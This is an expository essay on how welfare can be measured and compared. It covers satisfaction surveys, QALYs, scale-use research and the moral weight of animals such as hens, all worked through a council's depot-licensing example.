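Since 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The same survey asks how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and how worthwhile they find the things they do. The satisfaction question fits Sumner's theory best, while a hedonist would care more about the questions on yesterday's happiness and anxiety.

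HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses life satisfaction as its main measure but warns that asking people how satisfied they are with their lives misses some benefits. For example, a trip to the cinema is too brief to change most people's answers, and a slightly safer road may save somebody's life without anyone noticing the difference.

People also adapt to many changes, which makes their answers hard to interpret. If someone's score recovers after an injury, their life may have improved again, or they may have started to judge it by a lower standard. Amartya Sen has long objected that people who have been poor for years can learn to be content with very little. But people don't adapt to everything. The Treasury guidance gives a drop of 0.46 points for people in the UK who become unemployed, which lasts as long as they are out of work. It also cites research suggesting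 that people don't get used to noise, so the depot's neighbours may not adapt to it.

### Adding up moments

Experience sampling avoids asking people to sum up their lives. A phone or pager prompts them at random times, and they report how they feel at that moment. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed plotting such reports against time and taking the area under the curve as the person's happiness. If u(t) is how good or bad someone feels at time t, their happiness over a period of length T is:

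H = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

This formula expresses Bentham's view of pleasure, so it has the problems of hedonism. Ana's moments feel the same whether or not Ben is faithful, so her score is the same either way. The formula also needs a scale with equal steps, since an hour at +4 has to be worth exactly two hours at +2.

Kahneman wanted to record experiences as they happened because people remember them badly. In 1996 he and the physician Donald Redelmeier published a study in which 154 patients rated their pain every minute during colonoscopies lasting between 4 and 69 minutes. Afterwards, patients' overall ratings depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure had taken. Someone who measures welfare by adding up moments will say that the patients misremembered how much they had suffered, while someone else might say that people reasonably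 care about more than that sum.

In *Why I think Sam Harris is wrong about morality*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt reports that Kahneman eventually gave up the area-under-the-curve view. Haidt argues against the view by describing two lives. In the first, you have 60 easy and very happy years, then spend your last 20 unhappy, believing that you have wasted your life. In the second, you work hard, often fail and are rarely happy for 60 years, then succeed and spend your last 20 happy, feeling that your life has been meaningful. Haidt stipulates that the first life contains twice as much welfare, but thinks most people would still choose the second.

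Suppose the first person in Haidt's example is at +3 for 60 years and −3 for 20, for a total of 120, and the second is at 0 for 60 years and +3 for 20, for a total of 60. Anyone who prefers the second life, despite its lower total, must think either that the order of the moments matters or that something besides the moments does. Haidt's example doesn't show which, because the second life also contains great accomplishments, which are on most objective lists. Nozick's comparison of increasing and decreasing happiness is a better test of order, since it changes only whether happiness rises or falls. A hedonist could fairly reply that people underestimate the 60 happy years because they imagine looking back from the end, when the first person is miserable, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole preference.

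The shape of a life is a minor problem for a council deciding on a one-year licence, but a serious one for anyone who compares whole lives, as Clare has to.

### What people choose and what they would pay

Economists usually infer welfare from choices, which fits a desire theory. If someone takes the depot job over a day job, we learn that they prefer it, but not by how much. Choices between gambles reveal more. Suppose a worker prefers promotion to his present job, and his present job to redundancy. If he is indifferent between keeping the job and a gamble with a 60% chance of promotion and a 40% chance of redundancy, we can put redundancy at 0, promotion at 1 and the present job at 0.6. But a cautious person will give the present job a higher figure than a bold person will, even if they would enjoy each outcome equally. The 0 and the 1 are also arbitrary, so another worker's 0.6 may represent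 a much larger or smaller benefit.

Money seems to supply a common unit for measuring welfare. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for assessing public spending, describes two ways to put prices on things that nobody sells. Revealed preference uses behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near green space. Stated preference uses survey answers about what people would pay. The manual recommends stated preference only when robust data on behaviour aren't available, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent.

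People can also be wrong about what will affect them. Anglian Water, an English water company, commissioned a study of customers whose homes had flooded. HM Treasury uses the study's estimates of how much life satisfaction fell to value sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 per property, while a survey of what people would pay to reduce the risk gave £101,500. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures are about £16,400 and £7,200. The survey asked about a hypothetical risk, whereas the satisfaction figures came from actual floods, so bad predictions don't explain the whole gap.

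The more basic problem is that willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. Suppose each of the 50 workers would pay £300 for the benefits of the depot, and each of the 300 neighbours would pay £70 to avoid the noise. The workers' total is £15,000 and the neighbours' is £21,000, so the depot fails. But if the workers have less money, £300 may be a larger sacrifice for them than the same sum would be for a neighbour. The Green Book allows analysts to correct for this with a weight:

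weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

If the neighbours have the national median income and the workers have half of it, the weights are 1 and 2^1.3, or about 2.46. The workers' £15,000 then counts as about £36,900, and the depot passes. The exponent of 1.3 comes from a review of international evidence on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. To use it, the council must still assume that a pound does the same amount of good for any two people with the same income, which data on what they buy cannot establish.

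### Health measures

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is the nearest thing medicine has to a unit of welfare. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year with an illness usually falls between them. Researchers often find the weight for an illness with the time trade-off method. They ask people to imagine living for ten years with the illness, then ask how many years in full health would be equally good. If someone answers seven, the weight is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. Curing the illness for those ten years then gains 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 QALYs.

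The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, counts losses instead. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.3 and then dies 20 years early has lost 10 × 0.3 + 20 = 23 DALYs. The weights come largely from surveys in which people read descriptions of two patients and choose the healthier one. Those surveys are about health, so the results don't measure how much worse the patient's life is. The time trade-off comes closer to measuring welfare, but it measures preferences about lives that most respondents have only imagined.

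Healthy people may be bad at imagining life with an illness. In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and colleagues asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their moods at random moments for a week. The two groups reported similar moods, although healthy people expected that they would be much less happy on dialysis. A hedonist would conclude that the weights usually given to illness exaggerate the loss of welfare. A desire theorist could reply that the patients still strongly want healthy kidneys again.

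Ten more years of life count as 10 QALYs for a healthy person but only 7 for someone with a permanent condition weighted at 0.7. A health service that maximises QALYs would therefore save the healthy person first, even if both want equally to live. The QALY provides the unit that Harris's comparison requires, but it depends on an agreement about how to count health, and people still argue about the result.

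### From points to pounds

The Treasury guidance values a point-year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. In its example, a programme raises each participant's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, so the benefit per person is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year, with a range from £2,000 to £3,200. *The C-WELLBY* (2025), a paper on children's welfare, values a point-year at £15,920 in 2024 prices. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the guidance would change, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 version and announced no replacement, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

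Compared with today, the full depot licence would reduce welfare by 10 point-years, a loss worth £130,000 in 2019 prices (between £100,000 and £160,000). The day-only licence would bring a gain worth £130,000. Converting every option at the same price per point-year doesn't change their ranking, so the conversion matters only when the council compares welfare with money. Suppose a £170,000 barrier would halve the neighbours' loss for the year, saving 15 point-years. That saving is worth more than the barrier costs at £13,000 per point-year (£195,000), but less at £10,000 (£150,000).

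The lower end of the range is the government's value for a QALY, converted into points of life satisfaction. The QALY value is based on what people say about imagined illnesses. The upper end comes from a study of how life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. If M is annual income and β is the effect on satisfaction of a one-unit rise in log income, then a point is worth M/β for small changes. With average earnings of £30,673 and β = 1.96, this gives £15,649. The Treasury rounds the two figures to £10,000 and £16,000 and uses the midpoint as the official value.

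A constant price per point is also only an approximation. Under the income formula, someone would give up about £12,300 to gain a point for a year but would need about £20,400 to make up for losing one, because extra money does less good the more one has. The guidance suggests checking for this difference when a change is greater than about half a point, and none of the depot's changes is that large.

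### Do the scores predict what people do?

If satisfaction scores were meaningless, they would have no connection with behaviour. Kaiser and Oswald tested this in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), using about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people, collected over four decades in three countries. They checked whether people who gave low scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave later, and whether people who rated their health as poor were more likely to go to hospital.

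A single score predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social variables. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. This is strong evidence that the scores are in the right order, at least on average.

Kaiser and Oswald also found that the relationship was close to a straight line, so each step down the scale added about the same amount to the chance of leaving. This means the steps are equal only if the chance of leaving rises in proportion to unhappiness. If people put up with mild misery and leave suddenly when things get bad, a straight line would mean that the steps are unequal.

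### Stretching the scale

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that this uncertainty undermines most research on happiness. For example, suppose two people in one town both score 5, while two people in another score 2 and 7. The first town has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.5. Now suppose the steps near the top of the scale are larger than they look, so that a reported 7 stands for a true level of 10, while 2 and 5 stay as they are. The second town's average rises to 6, making it the happier town, even though the four people are still ranked in the same order.

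Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each by transforming the happiness scale in ways they considered plausible. Comparing medians would avoid these reversals, since stretching the scale never changes which median is higher. But the total reading requires the sum of everyone's gains and losses, and medians don't provide it.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur 2025, updated June 2026) asks how unevenly people would have to use the scale to reverse a result, and whether they use it that unevenly. Its index of unevenness is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring scores, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. The index is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole range.

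To find out how people use the scale, the researchers asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then to move sliders so that the spaces between the numbers matched what they had meant. The average index was 0.17, and about 36% of respondents said they wanted the steps to be equal. People might not know how they use a scale, so the researchers also compared other methods. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units. Most of these methods gave an average between 0.12 and 0.17.

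Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. Stretching the scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but only about 25% if the stretching was no more uneven than people's average use of the scale. Within that limit, almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers discussed reversed. So Bond and Lang are right that reversals are possible, but the main findings about what makes people better or worse off mostly hold.

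The sizes of the effects are less certain. In a sample of more than 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate that it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for the loss of life satisfaction that goes with unemployment, if the steps on the satisfaction scale are equal. If the steps are unequal to a realistic degree, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000. This uncertainty matters to the council because the total reading depends on the sizes of effects. It also makes the upper end of the Treasury's range less reliable, since that relies on the same kind of estimate.

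Laboratory results are similar. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* describes experiments in which participants rated their feelings directly and also judged which of two differences in feeling was larger. The researchers used these judgments to build a scale with equal steps. Most people's direct ratings departed from that scale, though the correlation between the two was usually around 0.8. More radically, *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* proposes that human pleasure and pain vary far more than people usually assume. If so, a fall from 1 to 0 might be many times worse than a fall from 5 to 4. This would make little difference to the depot, where nobody is near either end of the scale, but a council choosing between a quieter street and a clinic for severe pain could make a seriously wrong choice.

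### Does your 7 mean the same as mine?

Two people could both space the numbers on a scale evenly, yet each step could be larger for one of them because that person has a much wider range of feeling. The slider task can't detect this difference, because the ends of the scale are fixed and people only adjust the numbers between them.

In a 2023 paper, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues looked for differences in how people use rating scales. They gave about 3,350 online participants calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody, such as how dark a shape on the screen is. Some people spread their answers across the whole scale while others bunched them together, and some gave higher numbers throughout. People tended to use the scale in similar ways across topics, and their scale use varied with demographic characteristics. When the researchers corrected for these differences,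 some, but not all, standard findings about well-being changed.

If such habits were unrelated to whether someone was a worker or a neighbour, they would largely cancel out in a group of 50 or 300. They are more worrying when two groups differ in education or age, as these might. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that personal characteristics explained very little of how unevenly people spaced the numbers, but spacing the numbers unevenly is different from using a narrow part of the scale. The correction used by Benjamin and colleagues is also limited, because nobody can give two people the same feeling to rate in the way they can be shown the same grey circle.

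### Robbins, Harsanyi and other people's feelings

The economist Lionel Robbins thought this limit ruled out any scientific comparison. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that we can observe which of two things a person prefers, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. In 1938 he recalled a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's principle to a Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim, but he didn't see how to refute it by the methods that settle other factual disputes. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction when thinking about politics, but he denied that science had shown they were.

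If a council applied the Brahmin's claim about himself to the neighbours, it would count each of their points as ten. The day-only licence would then score 15 − 50 = −35, and no satisfaction survey could prove the council wrong.

The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people make these comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place. To compare a worker's gain with a neighbour's loss, you imagine having the worker's job, income, upbringing and tastes, then do the same for the neighbour, and ask which change you would care about more. Harsanyi thought this could give factual answers because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone. For example, people react differently to noise because their bodies and histories differ, and once you have allowed for all those differences, you should expect to react as they do.

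One difficulty is that the person doing the imagining has preferences too. Someone ambitious and someone easy-going could both understand Haidt's two lives perfectly and still disagree about which they would rather have. If Harsanyi replied that each must set aside their own tastes and take on those of the person they are imagining, it would be unclear whose preference decides between the two lives. The philosopher John Broome objected in 1993 that shared psychological laws don't solve this, because we might all agree about what would cause someone to prefer the first life without having that preference ourselves.

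Harsanyi also measured the strength of preferences by choices between gambles, so a cautious person's figures may reflect their dislike of risk as well as their welfare. He admitted that no experiment could directly test his assumption that similar people in similar circumstances have feelings of similar strength. Two workers might say and do the same things even if one feels everything more strongly.

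It is hard to hold this last doubt without also doubting that other people have feelings. We believe they do because their bodies and behaviour resemble ours, and the same evidence suggests that a broken leg hurts them more than a paper cut hurts us. Robbins asked for a kind of proof that we don't demand elsewhere. Still, the resemblance supports only rough comparisons. It gives no reason to think that one point for a worker equals exactly one point for a neighbour, rather than 1.6.

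### The exchange rate in the depot case

That difference is enough to change a verdict. If one of a worker's points is worth w of a neighbour's points, the full licence changes the total by 20w − 30, so the verdict changes when w passes 1.5. The total falls by 10 if w = 1 and rises by 2 if w = 1.6.

| Worth of a worker's point | Full licence | Refusal | Day-only licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −30 | +10 |
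| 1.6 | +2 | −18 | +19 |
| 5 | +70 | +50 | +70 |

A rate of 1.6 could arise because the workers report their feelings within a narrower part of the scale, or because the lower steps of the scale are larger for everyone. The second explanation would require little unevenness. If each of the five lowest steps were 1.6 times as large as each of the five highest, Kaiser and Lepinteur's index would be about 0.08, roughly half the average they found. This comparison doesn't show that the lower steps are larger, because people may space the numbers unevenly in different directions.

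The ranking depends much less on w than the totals do. The day-only licence stays ahead of the full licence until a worker's point is worth more than five of a neighbour's. Refusal does worse than the full licence whatever the value of w, since it gives the workers the same gain and takes quiet from more neighbours. A council can therefore compare each option with the best alternative using only a rough idea of w, but to compare each option with today it needs to know whether w is above 1.5, and the existing evidence on how people use scales isn't precise enough to settle that.

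## Deciding which other beings count, and for how much

Comparing a worker's point with a neighbour's is hard even though both can fill in a questionnaire, and comparing either with a hen's is harder. Suppose 2,000 hens also live beside the licensed site, and the lorries would lower each hen's welfare by 0.1 points for a year, on a ten-point scale from the worst a hen can fare to the best. The welfare test covers every sentient being, so if hens are sentient, the council has to count them. It then needs to know how many human points a hen's point is worth.

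### Suffering as the entry condition

In *A Utilitarian View*, an excerpt from his 1789 book, Bentham argued that what matters is whether a being can suffer. He thought reason and speech could not justify a line between humans and other animals, because a grown horse or dog is more rational, and better company, than a month-old baby. He still saw nothing wrong with eating animals, since "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse". He argued that animals don't dread the future as people do, and that slaughter is usually quicker than a natural death. This ignores the good life an animal might otherwise have had, which is a loss on the deprivation account.

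Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, turned Bentham's remark into an argument. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because a stone can't suffer and so has none, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. This doesn't require equal treatment, since a pig would gain nothing from a right to vote.

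The main argument for this principle starts from equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength and kindness, so if equality depended on equal abilities, we would have to give it up. Singer concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat others, not a description of them, and that species is no better a reason than race for ignoring somebody's suffering. To test for bias, Singer asks whether an experimenter would use an orphaned human infant in place of an adult ape or cat. If not, the experimenter must identify a relevant difference between them, but the infant is no more aware or self-directing than the animal.

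Biocentrists think even the capacity to suffer is too strict a condition for counting morally. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that every living thing has a good of its own. Drought is bad for an oak, whether or not anyone cares about it. One might object that rust is bad for a car in the same way. Biocentrists can reply that a car's purposes come from its makers, while a tree's growth and repair serve the tree itself. The difference is real, but it's unclear why it should matter morally if nothing that happens to the tree matters to it. The usual challenge to this doubt is the last-man case, in which the only surviving human destroys trees for no reason.

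If a plant's good counted as welfare, mowing a lawn would be wrong on the individual reading, because it would lower the welfare of thousands of beings. On the total reading, we would have to decide how much a plant's welfare counts relative to a person's. If it counted so little that plants never affected a decision, the view would be hard to distinguish in practice from one on which plants don't count.

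### Conscious beings who feel neither pleasure nor pain

Bentham and Singer both hold that a being must be able to feel good or bad to count morally. This ability is narrower than consciousness, which is having any subjective experience at all. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, separates the two by imagining "philosophical Vulcans", who see, think and act consciously but never have good or bad feelings such as pleasure or pain. They may still want to advance science or help their families, because they judge these things important.

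Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a conscious being that feels no pleasure or pain, to save an hour's drive, and about as bad as killing a human to save the same hour. To support this, he considers humans whose pleasures and pains are all very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd if losing that last trace of feeling made them worthless. If they matter only a little, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than the rest of us, which Chalmers finds obviously false.

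In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies answers that destroying a rainforest to save time on the way to work would also be monstrous, although a rainforest has no welfare. He suggests that we may object to killing a Vulcan only because other beings value Vulcans. Chalmers replies that his judgement stays the same if the Vulcan's death affects nobody else, so the rainforest comparison doesn't explain it.

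Smithies has a better argument against the claim that all conscious beings count. He imagines a Blob that drifts along the ocean floor, seeing red things and thinking "that is red", with no feelings about anything, including its own survival. Moving red objects nearer wouldn't benefit it, and it's hard to see what would. Smithies explains this by a version of the resonance constraint, on which a being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act. Chalmers is unsure about creatures that only have sensations, but he thinks conscious thought is enough to make a being count.

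The Blob case doesn't settle the matter for Vulcans, since they have goals and the Blob has none. Smithies therefore argues that a desire gives someone a reason only if it disposes them to feel pleased or displeased. He borrows an example of a man who turns on every radio he sees, without wanting to hear anything or enjoying it. The man seems to have no good reason to do this. But the man also doesn't think turning on radios is worthwhile, whereas a Vulcan scientist thinks science is. Chalmers also points to evidence from neuroscience that wanting and liking depend on separate brain systems, each of which can work without the other.

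Vulcans have no good or bad feelings, so on hedonism their welfare is always zero. Killing one lowers nobody's welfare, and the welfare test permits it. On a desire theory, the killing harms the Vulcan by frustrating its plans. Anyone who shares Chalmers's reaction that the killing is wrong therefore has to reject hedonism and widen the test to cover beings like Vulcans. This would make little difference to hens. Chalmers thinks good and bad feelings evolved so early that any conscious animal probably has them.

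### Whether status changes the weight

Singer's principle implies that a hen's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a human. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls this view unitarianism because it allows only one moral status. He thinks that animals count, but less than people, and that some animals count less than others. He argues that the features that make a being matter, such as the ability to think and plan, come in degrees, so unless something prevents it, we should expect beings with more of them to matter more.

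*All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) describes another of Kagan's arguments, which starts from the common view that we should give priority to the worst off. Even a mouse with a good life probably has far less welfare than most humans, so if mice have the same status as people, we should apparently devote much of our effort to helping them. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice have a lower status.

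Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that priority also depends on how much good we can do. If $10 buys either a malaria net for a person or some cheese for a mouse, the person's gain may be so much larger that the net comes first even though the mouse is worse off. The cheese might not help the mouse, since it could disturb its habitat. The argument they are answering also doesn't apply to someone who adds up welfare without favouring the worst off.

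They also accuse Kagan of counting the same abilities twice. A person's richer mental life already gives them more to lose, and Kagan then multiplies their loss because of that same mental life. Suppose a villain forces you to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately. The human's ability to appreciate art doesn't seem relevant to how you should divide it. This case is hard for Kagan because the human and the animal have the same at stake and differ only in status.

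Ranking by mental ability has awkward results among humans too. People with severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than others, and even ordinary adults would differ slightly in status. Kagan accepts a version of the first result, though he thinks someone gains some status from the fact that they could have been a person in the full sense. He tries to avoid the second by suggesting that people can reliably apply only a few levels, probably no more than about six, so that all ordinary adults share one. A unitarian might accept such levels as a rule of thumb while denying that they explain what makes an act wrong. Kagan thinks our current treatment of animals is a "moral horror" even on his ranking.

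### Evidence that a being is sentient

Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly. Sebo, in *Utilitarianism and Nonhuman Animals*, says we have to rely on anatomy, behaviour and evolutionary history. On that evidence, experts increasingly agree that all vertebrates are sentient, including fish. Many think octopuses probably are, while sponges, which have no nervous system, almost certainly aren't. The likelihood for insects is somewhere in between.

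The philosopher Jonathan Birch led a 2021 review for the British government that applied eight criteria to octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The criteria included whether an animal has nerve cells that detect damage, whether it tends its wounds, whether it will put up with an injury for a large enough reward, and whether painkillers change its behaviour. The review found strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and true crabs, and Parliament included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. In 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which says there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including insects.

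In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes a way to act before the science is settled. An animal is a "sentience candidate" when the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient and gives enough detail to suggest what might harm it. Birch argues that people should then take precautions in proportion to the risk, with panels of ordinary citizens deciding what is proportionate. This approach doesn't require estimating the probability that a crab, for example, feels pain.

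On the total reading, we need such a number to weigh a crab's possible pain against a person's certain benefit. Sebo gives the example of an ant that is 20–40% likely to be sentient and, if it is, can experience 10–20 units of happiness or suffering at a time. Multiplying the two gives an expected capacity of 2 to 8 units. An elephant would have far more, but there are only hundreds of thousands of elephants and probably more than a quadrillion ants, so ants might matter more in total.

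In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that, on widely held theories of mind, some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, those systems might have welfare even if they feel nothing. Chalmers thinks that welfare probably requires consciousness, and that conscious AI could arrive before AI that feels pleasure or pain. If it does, the disagreement about Vulcans would affect how we should treat real AI systems.

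### How Rethink Priorities compares species

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made the best-known attempt to quantify these comparisons in a study of 11 farmed species, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer between 2021 and 2022. It estimated each species' welfare range, which is the difference between the best and the worst that an animal can fare at a given moment, relative to the human range. A range of 0.5 means that the animal's best and worst states differ by half as much as a human's. The "best" human state is the average welfare of a person in full health, not the greatest pleasure anyone could feel.

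The project assumes that hedonism is true and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, so only the intensity of good and bad feelings matters. Since nobody can measure intensity directly, the researchers asked what such feelings are for. An animal might use them to judge how good or bad something is, to choose between options or to learn. The researchers listed about a hundred traits that could be connected with these functions and searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species. The traits include parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switch to a different one.

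Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned these judgements into numbers. If reviewers thought that a species "likely" had a trait, the program gave it a 75–100% chance of having it, and if they thought it likely lacked the trait, a chance of up to 25%. When no evidence existed, the program treated the trait as absent. It then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing a set of traits for the animal each time, and added them up, with five times as much weight on the traits the team was most confident about. If S is this sum and f is a formula that differs between models, then:

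welfare range if sentient = f(S for the animal) ÷ f(S for a human)

The program assumes that humans have every trait. One model adds up the traits, so an animal with half the human total gets 0.5. Another cubes the sum, which gives the same animal 0.5³ = 0.125. Another model divides the traits linked to pleasure and pain by those linked to thought, so a simple animal can score higher than a human. A ninth model ignores the traits and compares neuron counts.

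The team made a partial adjustment for how fast each species' vision works, in case some animals have more experience per second than people do. They also multiplied each figure by the probability that the species is sentient. To estimate that probability, they started from earlier researchers' judgements and raised or lowered them according to how many signs of sentience the species shows, compared with the number found in unconscious human processes. The estimates averaged about 93% for pigs and 88% for chickens. For shrimp, the team used the starting estimate for crabs, which averaged 43%.

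Giving all nine models equal weight produced the published estimates:

| Species | Median | Interval (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | from 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | from 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | from 0 (rounded) to 1.149 |

The interval for shrimp runs from almost zero to more than the value for a human. The very low figures come from the neuron model, since a chicken has only about 0.24% as many neurons as a person. Without that model, Duffy's 5th percentile rises from 0.002 to 0.086 for chickens and from 0.005 to 0.199 for pigs, while the medians hardly change. The bottom of the published interval for a chicken therefore depends mostly on whether neurons are the right thing to count.

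Rethink Priorities gives several reasons for doubting that neuron counts are a good measure of moral weight, and regards the weight it gave them as a compromise with people who favour them. Brobin (2026) points out in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that many neurons may do work unrelated to feeling, such as arithmetic, and that neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections.

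### Doubts about the figures

Brobin, who posted his critique in June 2026, is just as doubtful about adding up traits. A shrimp may score badly because it lacks a trait or because nobody has looked for it. The method also treats traits as present or absent, although bonobos and shrimp are "social" to very different degrees. If it counted 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen, humans and other complex animals might outscore simpler animals by much more, because they probably have many specialised abilities that simpler animals lack. It's also unclear how some traits relate to the intensity of feelings. An animal that can feel anxious has one more kind of bad feeling, but its worst feelings aren't necessarily any worse.

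Fischer accepted all these limitations in a reply to Brobin, but pointed out that filling gaps in the research would raise the figures for some neglected animals, while measuring traits by degree would lower some figures. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust by themselves. The case for them also depends on the assumption that, if hedonism is true, species probably don't differ much in how intensely they feel, so anyone who claims a large difference has to justify it.

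The starting assumption therefore matters more than the list of traits. Someone who begins by expecting a hen's feelings to be a thousandth as intense as a person's will find little in the list to change their mind. Fischer's starting point has some support, since pain helps a hen avoid injury much as it helps a person, and this doesn't obviously require intelligence. But larger brains may allow stronger feelings, and nobody has an independent measurement that could settle the question.

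Another worry is that the method gives significant weight to organisms that hardly anyone believes can feel. Grilo (2025), in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, applied two of the nine models to bacteria and set the other seven to zero. He assumed that bacteria have a 0.46% chance of being sentient. Each bacterium then gets a weight of about 0.00004. With 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth, their combined capacity for welfare comes to nearly five million billion times that of all living humans.

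The models produce this result because they can't easily give very small numbers. The model based on pleasure and pain has 37 equally weighted traits. If reviewers think an organism probably lacks a trait, the model still assigns it, on average, a 12.5% chance of having that trait. One such trait alone gives a welfare range of at least 0.125 ÷ 37, or about 0.003, before any adjustment for sentience. Grilo doesn't believe the figures for bacteria, and takes them as a reason to distrust the higher estimates too. He prefers the geometric mean of each estimate and the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's. For chickens this gives √(0.332 × 0.00256), or about 0.029.

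Fischer answered that the team never meant the method for organisms whose chance of sentience is extremely low, and admitted that they have no precise cut-off. Restricting a model to the cases it was built for is reasonable, but this restriction would be more convincing if it were based on a reason that applied to bacteria and not to shrimp, rather than on the strangeness of the result.

Fischer also said that the team now stands behind only the figures in its later book. Grilo reports the book's averages as 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens and 0.27 for shrimp, and calculates that the figure for shrimp is almost nine times the earlier one. Most of that increase comes from comparing the book's average with the earlier median. Duffy puts the earlier average for shrimp at 0.19, so the book raises the average by about 40%. When an estimate is this lopsided, choosing between the average and the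 median can change the figure more than several years of further research.

Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism might reduce its figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter on almost every theory of welfare. It calls its figures placeholders and encourages people to focus on orders of magnitude. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other.

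### What the hens do to the licence

Fischer has repeatedly warned against reading a figure of 0.33 as "one person equals three chickens". A welfare range compares possible feelings at a single moment. It doesn't measure how well an animal is actually doing or how long it will live. If an animal has a range of 0.5 and lives for 10 years, a human who lives for 80 years has 16 times its lifetime capacity for welfare, not twice.

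The figures can still help to compare changes in welfare. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, a chicken's welfare range is 0.1 of a human's, and leaving a cage takes a hen from halfway down the negative part of its range to a quarter of the way down. If both species can suffer as intensely as they can enjoy life, this gain of 25% of the hen's negative range is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of a healthy human year. The gain is larger if hens can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy life.

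The council can use the same reasoning, because the example already gives each hen's loss as a share of its range, along with how long the loss lasts. Together the hens lose 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 of their own points. Compared with refusal, the full licence raises human welfare by 20 point-years, so if a hen's point is worth c human points, the total changes by 20 − 200c. The threshold is c = 0.1, above which the licence fails.

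| Chicken weight | Where it comes from | Loss to hens | Total compared with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.869 | Published 95th percentile | 174 | −154 |
| 0.332 | Published median | 66 | −46 |
| 0.111 | Median cut by two-thirds for non-hedonists | 22 | −2 |
| 0.086 | 5th percentile without the neuron model | 17 | +3 |
| 0.029 | Grilo's average with neuron counts | 6 | +14 |
| 0.002 | Published 5th percentile | 0.4 | +20 |

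On Kagan's view, the hens' loss would count for still less. If hens had a status of 0.3, their 66 point-years would count as about 20, and the licence would break even. But on the individual reading, the weight makes no difference, because the licence is wrong if even one sentient hen loses anything.

All these calculations assume that the human satisfaction scale covers the whole human welfare range. It may not, since someone who answers 0 isn't necessarily in the worst agony a person can feel. If the scale covered only half the range, each human point would be worth half as much relative to a hen's, and the loss at the median weight would double to 133.

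Counting the hens can also change which option is best. So far refusal has ranked last, whichever baseline the council used. But if daytime lorries disturbed the hens as much as night ones, then at the median weight the day-only licence would score 40 − 66 = −26 relative to refusal, and refusal would rank first. If daytime lorries didn't disturb them, the day-only licence would stay ahead at +40.

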